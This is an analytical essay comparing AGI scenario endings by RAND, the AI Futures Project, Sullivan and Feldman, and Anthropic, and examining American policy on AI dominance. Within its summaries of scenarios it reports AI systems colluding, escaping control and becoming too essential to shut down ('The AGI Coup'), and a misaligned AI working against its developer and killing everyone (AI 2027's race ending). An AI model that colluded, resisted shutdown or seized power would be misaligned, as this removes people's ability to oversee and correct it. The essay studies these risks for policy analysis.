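# What counts as a good ending in national-security and AI-safety scenarios of AGI

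## What a scenario's ending says, and five questions to ask of it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. In the mid-2020s, a small literature emerged on what would happen if a company or a state built it. Much of this literature consists of scenarios, which are narratives that start near the present and continue until it is clear who or what has ended up in charge. Some are by American national-security analysts, and others are by researchers and forecasters in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep powerful AI from causing a catastrophe. Their endings differ, partly because the writers disagree about what counts as success.

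*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a 2025 paper by Pavel, Ke and colleagues at RAND, a nonprofit policy research organisation, describes a future called "The New '90s". American companies build AGI in close partnership with their government, foreign competitors trail by more than a year, and Washington decides who gets access. The paper lists this future among those in which AGI empowers the United States. The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In its "slowdown" ending, an American company discovers that its AI is working against it, falls back on a weaker model, and goes on to build a far more capable AI that obeys a committee of executives and officials. The group wrote this ending to depict humans staying in control.

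The United States comes out ahead in both stories, and RAND sorts scenarios by that outcome. *AI 2027* treats American supremacy as part of the plot and judges an ending by whether people or machines hold power.

### The concepts behind the endings

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task, a much higher bar than AGI. A world with AGI might still end up with several powers of comparable strength, but the AI Futures Project expects superintelligence to give the leading country a decisive advantage by default, meaning a lead large enough to impose terms on all rivals.

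The world could move quickly from one to the other through an intelligence explosion, which is very fast AI progress that occurs when AI systems do the research that improves AI. At one point in *AI 2027*, the leading company's systems make a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week, while the Chinese competitor is two months behind. At that pace, a two-month lead amounts to more than eight years of algorithmic progress at the old speed. This is why the outcomes of so many of the scenarios depend on leads that would look trivial in other industries.

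Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI. Engineers measure it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. According to the AI Futures Project, training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP, nearly 70 times as many as GPT-3. Anyone can copy an algorithm, but advanced chips come from a few factories, and the largest data centres are hard to hide. Export controls and proposed treaties therefore target chips.

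An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues the goals its designers meant it to have. Developers train these systems on data rather than programming their behaviour line by line, so a company can write down the goals it wants but has no sure way to check that training instilled them. The definition also leaves open whose goals the AI serves, so an AI that faithfully serves a dictator counts as aligned. *AI 2027* raises this problem midway through its slowdown branch, when the executives and officials realise that nobody has decided which humans an aligned AI will take orders from.

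### Who writes the scenarios

RAND began its work on the geopolitics of AGI in December 2023. Its guiding question, according to Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, is how the US government should respond to the potential emergence of AGI. The people working on it include technologists, diplomats, economists and philosophers, and they write for officials. Much of the work consists of games. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of simulations in which policymakers, executives and academics respond to a crisis caused by advanced AI.

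The AI Futures Project writes for a general audience. Its best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher, and another, Thomas Larsen, did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The group's stated goal for *AI 2027* was predictive accuracy. It ran about 25 tabletop exercises to inform the scenario and offered prizes for the best rival scenarios. The group says its broader mission is to help make AGI go well.

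The national-security and AI-safety communities overlap. RAND's report cites *AI 2027*, and in one of its eight futures, "The AGI Coup", AI systems escape human control. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that a technology smarter than humans may escape the controls built for it (CNAS, 2025). Security analysts also don't always define success as American advantage. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) sets two prerequisites for humanity to benefit from AI: people must keep meaningful agency alongside it, and the world needs a security architecture stable enough to make that possible. Neither prerequisite, as stated, includes an American lead. The main difference is that, by default, security analysts ask how AGI affects the balance between states, while AI-safety researchers ask how it affects the balance between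 humans and machines.

### Forecasts, recommendations, planning cases and survival branches

Readers can easily mistake a predicted ending for one the writer hopes for, because people write scenario endings for at least four different purposes.

A forecast describes what its authors think is likely, which may not be what they hope for. The "race" ending of *AI 2027*, in which a misaligned AI kills everyone, is a forecast in this sense. Its authors wrote this ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them at each step.

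A recommendation describes what its writers want people to do. The clearest case is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, whose "Plan A" is a verified slowdown agreed with China. It also involves some forecasting, because the group recommends adopting the plan and then predicts what would follow. Scott Alexander, who contributed writing to both scenarios, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the scenario assumes America makes good choices, while every other country acts in its own interest. Objecting that no American government would be so wise therefore misses the point, but it is fair to object that China would never sign, since the scenario is meant to make China's behaviour believable.

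Planning cases exist to test policy. RAND's eight futures are an example. Pavel and colleagues chose them for the size of their impact over their probability, and the futures come with no policy recommendations. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), which reports on a series of games about the day after AGI arrives, shows how such a case can expose the assumption behind policy advice. Participants' advice to the government depended on how much time they thought it had. Those who believed that the first mover would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

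A planning scenario still reveals something about its authors' values, because they have to choose how to sort the scenarios. Pavel and colleagues sort theirs by whether AGI empowers the United States, empowers its adversaries, disempowers both or never arrives. The last two categories reflect the reluctance of the experts they interviewed to reduce the outcome to America "winning" or "losing". The categories are still based on national power, and there is no separate one for a future in which AGI empowers the United States and its rivals in proportion.

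The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* belongs to the fourth kind, a branch written to show that survival is possible. After finishing the race ending, the authors returned to the point where the company must decide whether to keep using its suspect AI, and looked for the most likely route from there to an outcome in which humans remain in control. They had to accept everything the story had already established, including a misaligned AI, a Chinese competitor two months behind, and great power held by very few people. The slowdown ending is therefore their best guess at how the world might muddle through from a bad position, rather than an outcome they chose as a goal.

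*AI 2027* says so twice, in boxes set into the text. It endorses the decision to slow down over the decision to race, but it rejects many of the other choices in the slowdown branch and calls the branch's technical assumptions optimistic. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* is blunter and finds "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the branch. Stronger evidence came a year later, when the same group's *AI 2040* summed up the earlier scenario as a prediction of "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". The race ending is the extinction, so the supposedly happy ending must be the concentration of power, which the group now presents as something to avoid.

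A scenario's survival branch shows the least its authors would accept over disaster. Critics who treat the slowdown ending of AI 2027, in which an American committee controls a superintelligence, as the AI-safety community's utopia are attacking a position that AI 2027 explicitly disowns.

### Three success conditions

A success condition is what must be true at the end of a scenario for its authors to call the outcome good. Three such conditions cover most of the endings in this literature.

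One ending is lasting dominance by the United States, alone or with its allies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a common version, in which a coalition of democracies stays ahead and then uses its lead to pressure everyone else into a non-proliferation regime. In such an ending, the winner imposes restraint on its rivals.

Verified restraint requires limits on AI development and a way for each side to check that the other is keeping them, without relying on trust. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang dismiss a voluntary moratorium as more an aspiration than a viable plan, because it depends on every great power standing down together. The usual reply to that objection is inspection, but whether inspection would work is also disputed, partly on technical grounds.

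The most demanding condition is aligned superintelligence under legitimate oversight, which means control by people or bodies who were properly authorised, can be held to account and can be replaced. An ending can meet one half of this condition without the other, for example if engineers solve alignment but hand the system to a junta.

None of the three conditions implies another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China caps the scale of AI training, tracks chips, verifies how they are used and bans research that leads towards superintelligence. If the treaty held, restraint would be verified, but the United States would not gain dominance, since the caps would also bind American companies, and there would be no superintelligence to oversee. Each of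 the other two conditions can also hold without the rest. A state might dominate the world with AGI well short of superintelligence, with no treaty in force and rulers who answer to nobody. Or a properly constituted international body might oversee a superintelligence when no country leads and the limits on training have lapsed.

The conditions are logically independent, but they can still conflict in practice. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* warns that any group controlling a superintelligence would be strong enough to escape political checks and balances. If that is right, the surest way to achieve dominance is also likely to end legitimate oversight, and an author who wants both has to explain what would stop the winners from holding on to power without oversight.

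### The five questions

Labels such as "slowdown" or "US leadership" leave out most of this. Readers can find it by asking five questions, which apply equally to a RAND planning case and an AI-safety recommendation.

1. Who holds power? It may be a state, a company, a committee or the AI itself. National labels mislead here: in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* "America" wins, but command of the AI rests with between ten and twenty people.

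2. What restrains rivals? In "The New '90s" it is American superiority, which export controls and tight security protect. Under a treaty it is inspection. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sketches a third arrangement, in which countries keep AI at safe levels by threatening to interfere with each other's projects. Each fails in its own way, the first as soon as the leader's margin shrinks.

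3. Is the AI aligned, and to whom? "The New '90s" takes success in alignment as an assumption, while the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* spends several fictional months on the research. An author may reasonably assume the problem away to study something else. The ending then gives no evidence that the problem is soluble.

4. Who authorised the outcome? Voters, a legislature or the parties to a treaty might have done so, or nobody. The question extends to people outside the two leading countries, including the middle powers, states with enough wealth, technology or diplomatic weight to affect the outcome, who may find that others have settled their future for them.

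5. Can it be reversed? A distribution of power or values that can no longer be changed is called lock-in, and most of these authors fear it in somebody else's hands. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview about Plan A, list keeping the whole transition reversible among the plan's aims. But reversibility also has a cost, since an agreement that is easy to undo may not last. It matters a great deal who can do the undoing. Members who vote to end a treaty are using a safeguard. In RAND's "The Corked Bottle", the United States and China sign a treaty restricting AGI and both go on funding it anyway, so either could undo the arrangement without asking anyone.

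## RAND's eight AGI futures, sorted by what they do to American power

RAND published its eight futures in July 2025. Pavel and colleagues assumed that AGI is possible and will transform the world, and asked what international politics might look like afterwards. They drafted scenarios, discussed them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and then rewrote them. They borrowed from assumption-based planning, a RAND technique in which analysts list the assumptions behind a plan so they can watch for signs that one is failing. Each future therefore has a short narrative and a discussion of what would have to be true for it to happen.

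### The two dimensions

One dimension is how centralised AGI development is. If building AGI takes enormous compute, only a few companies and states can afford it, but a breakthrough that makes training cheap could let many more build it. Pavel and colleagues chose this dimension because their interviewees kept raising it and Washington can influence it, for example by restricting exports of advanced chips.

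The other dimension is how each country's power changes from what it was before AGI. Combining the two levels of centralisation with the four possible results gives eight futures.

| Result | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| US adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
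| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Scenario planners often build their grids from two causes instead. UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, advises teams to pick two drivers of change and explore how they interact, so the team has to work out the outcome in each box. Pavel and colleagues fixed the outcomes first and then wrote stories that lead to them, which is a sensible way to find out what an American win would require. But the table doesn't show how likely such a win is, since two of the eight futures favour the United States because the grid has two boxes for that result.

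### Futures with several developers

In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI. The technology favours neither attack nor defence, so the military balance holds, and American firms, universities and agencies put it to use fastest. Washington and its allies deny their rivals the chips and data needed to train the best systems, which widens the gap. The United States becomes the leading power, and its allies share in the gains. Pavel and colleagues think many policymakers and technologists hope for this outcome. It depends on the allies continuing to cooperate, because the United States does not control the chip supply chain alone. It also depends on technical leadership bringing geopolitical advantage, which they consider uncertain, since a country that copies quickly might get most of the benefit.

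"Cold War 2" ends with the United States and China roughly equal in power. AGI stays expensive, so only large companies and states can build it, and both countries succeed despite trying to deny each other resources. Both fill their armed forces with autonomous weapons and try to make other countries dependent on their systems. With Taiwan and the South China Sea still in dispute, the risk of an accidental war grows, and the rivalry makes it hard to cooperate on safety.

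In "The Wild Frontier", AGI is cheap. Developers release powerful models openly, thieves steal others, and export controls fail. Corporations, criminals and political radicals all get systems as good as those of governments, and some reckless actors train superintelligence. At the end, states still exist but nobody is in charge, and governments spend their resources fighting off newly powerful opponents and cleaning up after malfunctions.

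"The Corked Bottle" begins with an accident, such as a large malfunction that damages critical infrastructure. Alarmed governments sign a treaty that restricts AGI development and opens their data centres to international monitoring. The treaty slows the United States and China, but both cheat, and the monitoring is too patchy for either to be sure whether the other is complying. They remain the two leading powers and keep AGI away from nonstate actors. Pavel and colleagues describe their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would do better if both complied, but each does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

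### Futures with a single leader

The United States gains the most power in "The New '90s". AI is much better at finding security holes than at fixing them, so the government decides that letting it spread is too dangerous and takes direct control of its development. American AGI then speeds up research in biology, materials and manufacturing, and the resulting growth strengthens the military. Other countries fall years behind in putting AGI to use.

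"Authoritarian Advantage" assumes that AGI suits dictatorships and puts China in the lead. Surveillance systems identify dissidents with near-perfect accuracy, and robots replace low-skilled workers. Autocrats have long had subordinates who tell them what they want to hear, but a loyal AGI can give them honest advice. Meanwhile, the American government is preoccupied with disinformation, unemployment and unrest, and its protectionist policies alienate allies.

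In "The AGI Coup", a few companies race to build AGI, and armed forces come to rely on it for critical tasks. The companies' safeguards fail because they are rushed. The AGIs coordinate to pursue their own goals, and by the time people notice, the systems are too essential to turn off. A coalition controlled by AGIs becomes the dominant power. RAND admits that collusion on this scale goes well beyond anything researchers have demonstrated, and it does not try to explain how the takeover would work.

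In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China's leaders watch the American lead grow while export controls cut them off from advanced chips. They conclude that they are about to fall behind permanently and must act first, perhaps by threatening Taiwan, which dominates advanced chip manufacturing. Pavel and colleagues compare this with Japan's reasoning before it attacked Pearl Harbor. The scenario ends in a conflict that could spiral out of control, so nobody clearly ends up with power. It counts as a halt because Pavel and colleagues assume that whoever controls the key points of the AI supply chain can stop a rival's programme.

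RAND does not claim that its eight futures are complete. Its researchers interviewed mainly AI experts and warn that the scenarios may reflect those experts' blind spots and focus on technical matters. They also concede that the two dimensions are not fully independent, since political decisions help determine how centralised AGI becomes.

### What the yardstick does to three endings

Pavel and colleagues define a halt as development that stops before AGI arrives and "therefore, has no impact on geopolitics". "The Corked Bottle" fits this definition poorly, because foreign monitors watch American and Chinese data centres and both governments consider openly breaking the treaty. Development doesn't fully stop either, since both governments continue to fund it. The halted row is defined by the absence of AGI, so it includes both this treaty and a slide into war between nuclear powers. The table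 therefore doesn't show whether stopping would be good or bad. None of the eight futures includes a negotiated halt that holds, which is the ending that supporters of a ban on superintelligence want.

"The AGI Coup", in which AI takes over, and "The Wild Frontier" both count as a loss of power for the United States and its adversaries, since governments lose influence in each. Most AI-safety researchers would consider the difference between these two futures the largest in the table, because people might still repair the dangerous world of "The Wild Frontier", whereas in "The AGI Coup" they can no longer turn off the systems that govern them.

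Pavel and colleagues put a win for the American-led coalition in the top row and call it positive "from a U.S. perspective". American dominance without the allies goes in the same row, so the table cannot show that several governments have a say in one of these worlds and only one does in the other. Parity with China counts as a gain for America's adversaries, because the United States had an edge before AGI and has lost it. "Cold War 2" would stay in that row even if Americans were far richer in it than they are today. Pavel and colleagues didn't give proportional gains for both sides their own row, because such gains tend to favour one side.

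The team had first used a different standard. In the interview protocol, printed as an appendix, it sorted the draft scenarios under "Governance Wins" and "Governance Loses". The wins included an early version of "The Corked Bottle", in which development stops because the risks seem too great, and "New Renaissance", in which humanity keeps AGI in check and uses it for an age of discovery. A world in which one country or alliance controls AGI and shuts everyone else out was a loss.

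"The New '90s" closely resembles that last world, but it now sits in the row where the United States gains power. RAND doesn't explain the change, which may only reflect a shift in subject from governance to geopolitics. Still, it shows how much the grade depends on the measure, because American dominance went from a failure to a favourable result without becoming any better for the countries it excludes.

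The final table also omits some cooperative endings. One is "New Renaissance". Another comes from RAND's earlier work. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) sorted four futures by who controls AI, including one in which a consortium of many governments, companies and research institutions develops AI together and tests whether it is trustworthy. The closest of the eight futures is the coalition of democracies, but that coalition works partly by keeping its rivals out. Some of the 26 interviewees did favour a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European physics laboratory that many countries run jointly. Others doubted that rival powers could manage it and preferred permanent leadership by the United States and trusted partners.

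### Alignment and legitimacy

Alignment is a background assumption in the futures that favour the United States. For the coalition of democracies, Pavel and colleagues assume that policymakers and developers can make AGI reliable, though they note that researchers still disagree about whether and how anyone could do this. "The New '90s" lists success in alignment among the reasons for the American lead. Nobody in either scenario has to solve the alignment problem, and no American decision depends on it. "Authoritarian Advantage" makes the same assumption for a dictator, whose AI adviser is loyal and truthful from the start.

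RAND explains why alignment fails in two of its scenarios. Companies rush in "The AGI Coup", and "The Wild Frontier" has too many developers for safety standards to hold. These explanations suggest that the speed and structure of the race affect whether AI ends up aligned. If so, alignment depends partly on geopolitics, although RAND treats it as a separate technical question when discussing the coalition. A government that races to secure an American win might make the coup more likely, and a reader who compares the rows will not see that connection. In the conclusion, RAND does acknowledge that the difficulty of alignment creates serious risks even when the geopolitics are favourable, and suggests that safety protocols may be necessary on every path.

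RAND pays less attention to legitimacy. It assumes that AGI in "The New '90s" supports the legitimacy of the state or at least doesn't undermine it, but by this it means that the government survives the disruption and keeps its authority. That is different from deserving authority, and RAND doesn't ask who supervises the officials in charge of AGI, or whether Congress, the courts or voters could remove them. Civil liberties come up mainly in "Authoritarian Advantage", where privacy laws and public consultation may slow democracies down. Yet some of the people RAND interviewed feared that concentrating AGI in a few companies or states would threaten democracy. A future in which an American president used AGI to escape constitutional limits could still count as a gain in American power, as long as the country grew stronger relative to others.

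### The reply open to RAND

RAND can answer this criticism by pointing to its audience. Its work on AGI exists to advise the US government, which has particular responsibilities to its own citizens. Pavel and colleagues could hardly help American officials prepare without telling them what each future would do to the United States. Six of the eight futures are also not American wins, and these include Chinese dominance, a takeover by machines and a possible war.

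Other RAND researchers have supplied arguments for this reply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that two policymakers may accept the same forecast and still choose differently, because they bring their own values and objectives to it. On that view, an analyst's job is to describe the possibilities and leave others to decide which is best. *The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026) gives the moral case for putting one's own country first. It uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between agent-neutral reasons, which apply to everyone, and agent-relative reasons, which come from a particular role or relationship. Suffering is bad, so everyone has a reason to prevent it, but the duty to protect Americans falls on American leaders in particular.

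The reply is right about the purpose of the work. A planner can study an American defeat without wanting it, or an American victory without claiming it would be good for humanity. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* argues that a race may serve a country's interests, but that showing the country morally ought to race also requires showing that its victory would be much better for the world. Pavel and colleagues never argue that an American victory would be much better for the world, and critics should not attribute that claim to them.

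But the reply doesn't fully justify judging the futures by American power, because Americans' interests are broader than relative power. They include surviving, keeping control of their own government and sharing the benefits of new technology even when China benefits just as much. Cibralic also thinks leaders should first rule out some strategies because of their catastrophic and irreversible risks, and may favour their own citizens only when choosing among the rest. Applying this to the eight futures would mean first asking which policies might lead to a machine takeover or a great-power war, and only then comparing gains in national power.

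Sorting the futures by American power also affects the advice. The individual futures come without recommendations, but the conclusion describes investment in American leadership as a foundational strategy across several favourable scenarios. That follows easily if "favourable" means that the United States gains power, but much less easily if the aim is to avoid the coup or the war. RAND as an institution is not committed to judging futures by American power. Predd and colleagues put human agency and global stability first, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) presents a strategy that is expressly not a plan for winning the race.

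### Five questions about "The New '90s"

"The New '90s" is the future most favourable to American power, since the United States does not have to share control even with its allies. The US government holds power in this future, but it is unclear which part of the government controls AGI. It could be a president, an intelligence agency or a new body answerable to Congress, and the consequences for Americans would be very different in each case.

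Rivals hold back because they are too weak to do anything else. RAND suggests that export controls and tight security may keep them weak, as may a failure to find technical methods that need less compute. Any of these barriers could fail. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) also argues that building AGI first would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to find valuable tasks that AGI can do more cheaply than the alternatives.

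Even a real lead might not keep the peace. "Mushroom Cloud Computing" begins from much the same position, with the United States pulling ahead and China short of chips, but China decides to take radical action. "The New '90s" avoids that result by assuming that America's adversaries are too weak to challenge it, but it skips the dangerous period before they become that weak.

The AI is assumed to be aligned, presumably to the government that controls it. The government decided to take over AGI development, and no legislature or election plays a part in the scenario. People in other countries have even less of a say. Washington decides who may use AGI and how the benefits are distributed. Because it depends so little on foreign suppliers, its allies lack the bargaining power they have in the coalition of democracies.

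Nobody in "The New '90s" has a way to reverse the arrangement. It may not fade by itself, as Britain's early industrial lead and the American supremacy of the 1990s did, because AGI gives its owner advantages that compound. Pavel and colleagues themselves regard these historical analogies as weak. When they explain why China might go to war in "Mushroom Cloud Computing", they describe the leader's gains in power as potentially irreversible. If that fear is justified, "The New '90s" could end in lock-in, with the rest of the world depending on the restraint of an American government it cannot remove.

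## Lasting American advantage as the definition of success

RAND described American dominance without recommending it, but other writers recommend a lasting American lead. One example is *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026), by Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman. Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Feldman is a law student who used to build AI systems for the US government. They argue that Washington cannot know how AI will develop, so it needs a strategy that keeps the United States ahead in several possible futures.

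### Eight worlds and one goal

Sullivan and Feldman start from three questions. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or level off for a long time at systems that are brilliant in some areas and poor in others? Can rivals copy a breakthrough quickly? And is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or concentrating on putting AI to use and planning to imitate American models later? They consider two possible answers to each question, which gives eight possible worlds.

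| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | Washington's main task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | Within reach | Hard | Racing | Get there first while managing the danger with China |
| Two | Within reach | Hard | Not racing | Use a large lead well and win other countries' trust |
| Three | Within reach | Easy | Racing | Withstand AI-enabled attacks |
| Four | Within reach | Easy | Not racing | Decide how to use a brief lead |
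| Five | Out of reach for now | Hard | Racing | Fund research for the long term and spread American systems |
| Six | Out of reach for now | Hard | Not racing | Turn a comfortable lead into prosperity |
| Seven | Out of reach for now | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems faster than China spreads its own |
| Eight | Out of reach for now | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the global default |

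Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds are circumstances in which Washington might have to act, with the same goal in each, whereas RAND's eight futures are outcomes, some of them bad for the United States. They define success as using AI to strengthen national security, widely shared prosperity and democratic values at home and among allies. They add that AI can extend American military, economic, technological and diplomatic advantages over China. Their definition is broader than relative power, since Americans could become safer and richer while China did too. But Sullivan and Feldman don't say which aim should take priority when their aims conflict, and two of their three questions are about whether a rival can catch up.

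World One resembles both an arms race and a space race. Washington might need a second Manhattan Project, with emergency powers over industry, and would have to choose between one closely guarded developer and several competing ones. It would tighten export controls as far as it could enforce them. Sullivan and Feldman also consider a pact with China, under which both countries would hold back until their safety systems caught up. They expect it to be fragile, because the two governments distrust each other, would struggle to verify compliance and could gain a great deal by cheating.

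In World Two, China is not racing, so the United States could slow down on its own to let safety work keep pace. It would still have to guard its models and stop Chinese buyers from acquiring the intellectual property of failed American companies. The harder problem would be other countries' fear of so much power in one place. Sullivan and Feldman compare winning their trust to the task America faced in 1945, and expect it to be more difficult this time.

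In World Three, copying is easy, so Washington could not hold its rivals back. It would focus on protecting computer networks, infrastructure and public health, and it would keep racing mainly to avoid a period of vulnerability. An agreement with China looks more achievable than in World One, because both governments would fear superintelligence spreading to terrorists and rogue states.

World Seven has no superintelligence, and no country can keep a breakthrough to itself for long. Sullivan and Feldman want Washington to help American and allied companies build data centres and networks abroad, and they think openly releasing safe versions of key models might be its best course. Secrecy, which is essential in World One, would achieve little. Export controls would help less and in extreme cases could harm the American effort.

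These comparisons are the most useful part of the essay. Two officials with the same goal may disagree about secrecy or chip exports only because they imagine different worlds. Sullivan and Feldman advise the government to plan for the world it thinks most likely, prepare for the most dangerous ones, and note which policies it could reverse if it proved wrong.

The framework tests policies and takes the goal as given. None of its three questions is about whether a superintelligence would obey the people who built it. Sullivan and Feldman suggest adding a distinction between beneficial and dangerous superintelligence if it becomes apparent that superintelligence is within reach. But half of their worlds already assume that it is, and in those worlds the value of an American lead depends on whether the superintelligence is beneficial or dangerous. Loss of control is a central concern in World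 One, but none of the eight worlds has the United States coming first and then losing control of what it has built.

### The argument for a democratic lead

Sullivan and Feldman mostly assume that American advantage is good, while Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues the point at length. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, has a commercial interest in this conclusion because the policies it supports would hold back its Chinese competitors. The argument may still be right, but that interest is a reason to check it carefully.

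The argument starts from the claim that advanced AI gives power to whoever has it first. Anthropic's example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026, which can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the weaknesses. Armed forces could deploy new AI capabilities within weeks. AI also speeds up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI can become a lead in other technologies.

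The next claim is that a dictatorship could use this power to make itself permanent. Dictators have always needed people to watch and punish their subjects, and those people can refuse. Anthropic argues that AI could do this work instead, which would remove that limit on a dictator's power. Foreign pressure might also fail. Sullivan and Feldman note that once AI can improve itself, the leading country may get so far ahead that no other can catch up, although they treat this as an extreme case. If both happened, neither its own people nor other countries could remove the dictatorship.

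A democracy with the same lead would be less dangerous, because voters can replace its leaders and courts can restrain them. Anthropic therefore wants elected governments to shape the rules for AI. It also argues that a close race would be bad for everyone, since companies would be pressured to skip safety tests and governments would hesitate to regulate. It says Chinese developers take fewer precautions, and reports as evidence that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. If a decisive Chinese lead and a close race are both dangerous, a large democratic lead is the safest of the three outcomes.

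Anthropic also thinks such a lead is achievable. It cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic believes democracies could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 if Washington closed the loopholes in its controls.

The case for taking large risks to prevent a Chinese lead depends heavily on whether an early lead can become permanent. If rivals usually catch up within a few years, a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but the world could recover from it.

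The argument also relies on a difference between democracies and dictatorships that AI might erode. A ruler who no longer needs soldiers and police to carry out orders is harder to restrain in any country. Anthropic applies this reasoning to the Chinese Communist Party, but it also applies to an American president. The danger is smaller in the United States, which starts with elections, courts and a free press. But an American lead is safer only if those institutions can restrain whoever controls the AI, and Anthropic doesn't explain how they would.

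Preventing a Chinese victory doesn't require an American one, because two powers of similar strength could each stop the other from dominating the world. In Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028, Chinese models are still a few months behind American ones. China has more dangerous hackers, uses AI more effectively in its economy and armed forces, and sells cheap systems around the world, but it has no decisive advantage. The case for preferring a long American lead to this scenario therefore has to rest on the harm China could do as an equal and on the claim that close races make developers careless, rather than on the fear of a permanent world dictatorship.

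Finally, all of this assumes that the leading country can control its AI. If it can't, it matters little which country built it.

### The Two Moonshots exercise

RAND has run an exercise, Two Moonshots, in which players had to decide how much a lead was worth. Predd and colleagues reported on six runs of it in October 2025. According to RAND's report on a companion scenario, exercises in this series simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee, the group of senior officials who advise the president on national security. The players take the parts of its members, and someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion.

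Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 sessions across the nine scenarios in the series, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. Each session lasted two hours, so the average group had about 13 players.

Two Moonshots had two turns. In the first, intelligence agencies reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company said its system had crossed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI, and it asked for direct government support. The players then had to recommend what the president should do.

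Participants first wanted reliable information, because they had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the company was right about its system. They wanted the government to be able to assess such claims itself. They also wanted a framework for working with AI companies. Many recommended investing in AI and loosening energy regulations, and some suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or classified data. They debated what harm would follow if China crossed the AGI threshold first, and wanted officials to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage.

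Players disagreed most sharply about which danger mattered more. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or obstruct China's, while those most worried about AI safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China that would protect people in the long run.

The set-up encouraged players to think in terms of advantage, since they were advising an American president and the crisis began with a Chinese programme. Some were still willing to trade advantage for an understanding with Beijing, so people who take on the job of protecting the United States don't all conclude that it has to stay ahead. Six sessions are too few to show how common this willingness is among real officials.

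### How Washington words the goal

The White House has been blunter, publishing its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". In the foreword, President Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson (2026) criticise the plan in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quoting its reasoning that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan compares the contest to the space race and includes America's allies among the intended winners. It also covers safety, including evaluations, biosecurity and research on how AI systems work internally, according to the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*.

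Some later statements used milder words. At a February 2026 summit in India, the American delegation offered allies advanced AI of their own and rejected global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In a June fact sheet, the White House (2026) said one executive order was meant to keep the United States the global leader in AI innovation. It also called the American military the "premier AI-enabled fighting force", citing agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks.

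On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the accord covers more than superintelligence in the usual sense. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of protection: companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire outside auditors, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulations.

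The government still sought American dominance in AI after the accord was signed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that Trump increasingly sees this dominance as central to his legacy. Three days after the signing, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down cooperation with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. The accord makes safety a task for American companies, and none of its four layers could restrain or reassure a rival country.

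Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, arguing that the US military should worry more about moving too slowly than about imperfect alignment.

### Do leads last?

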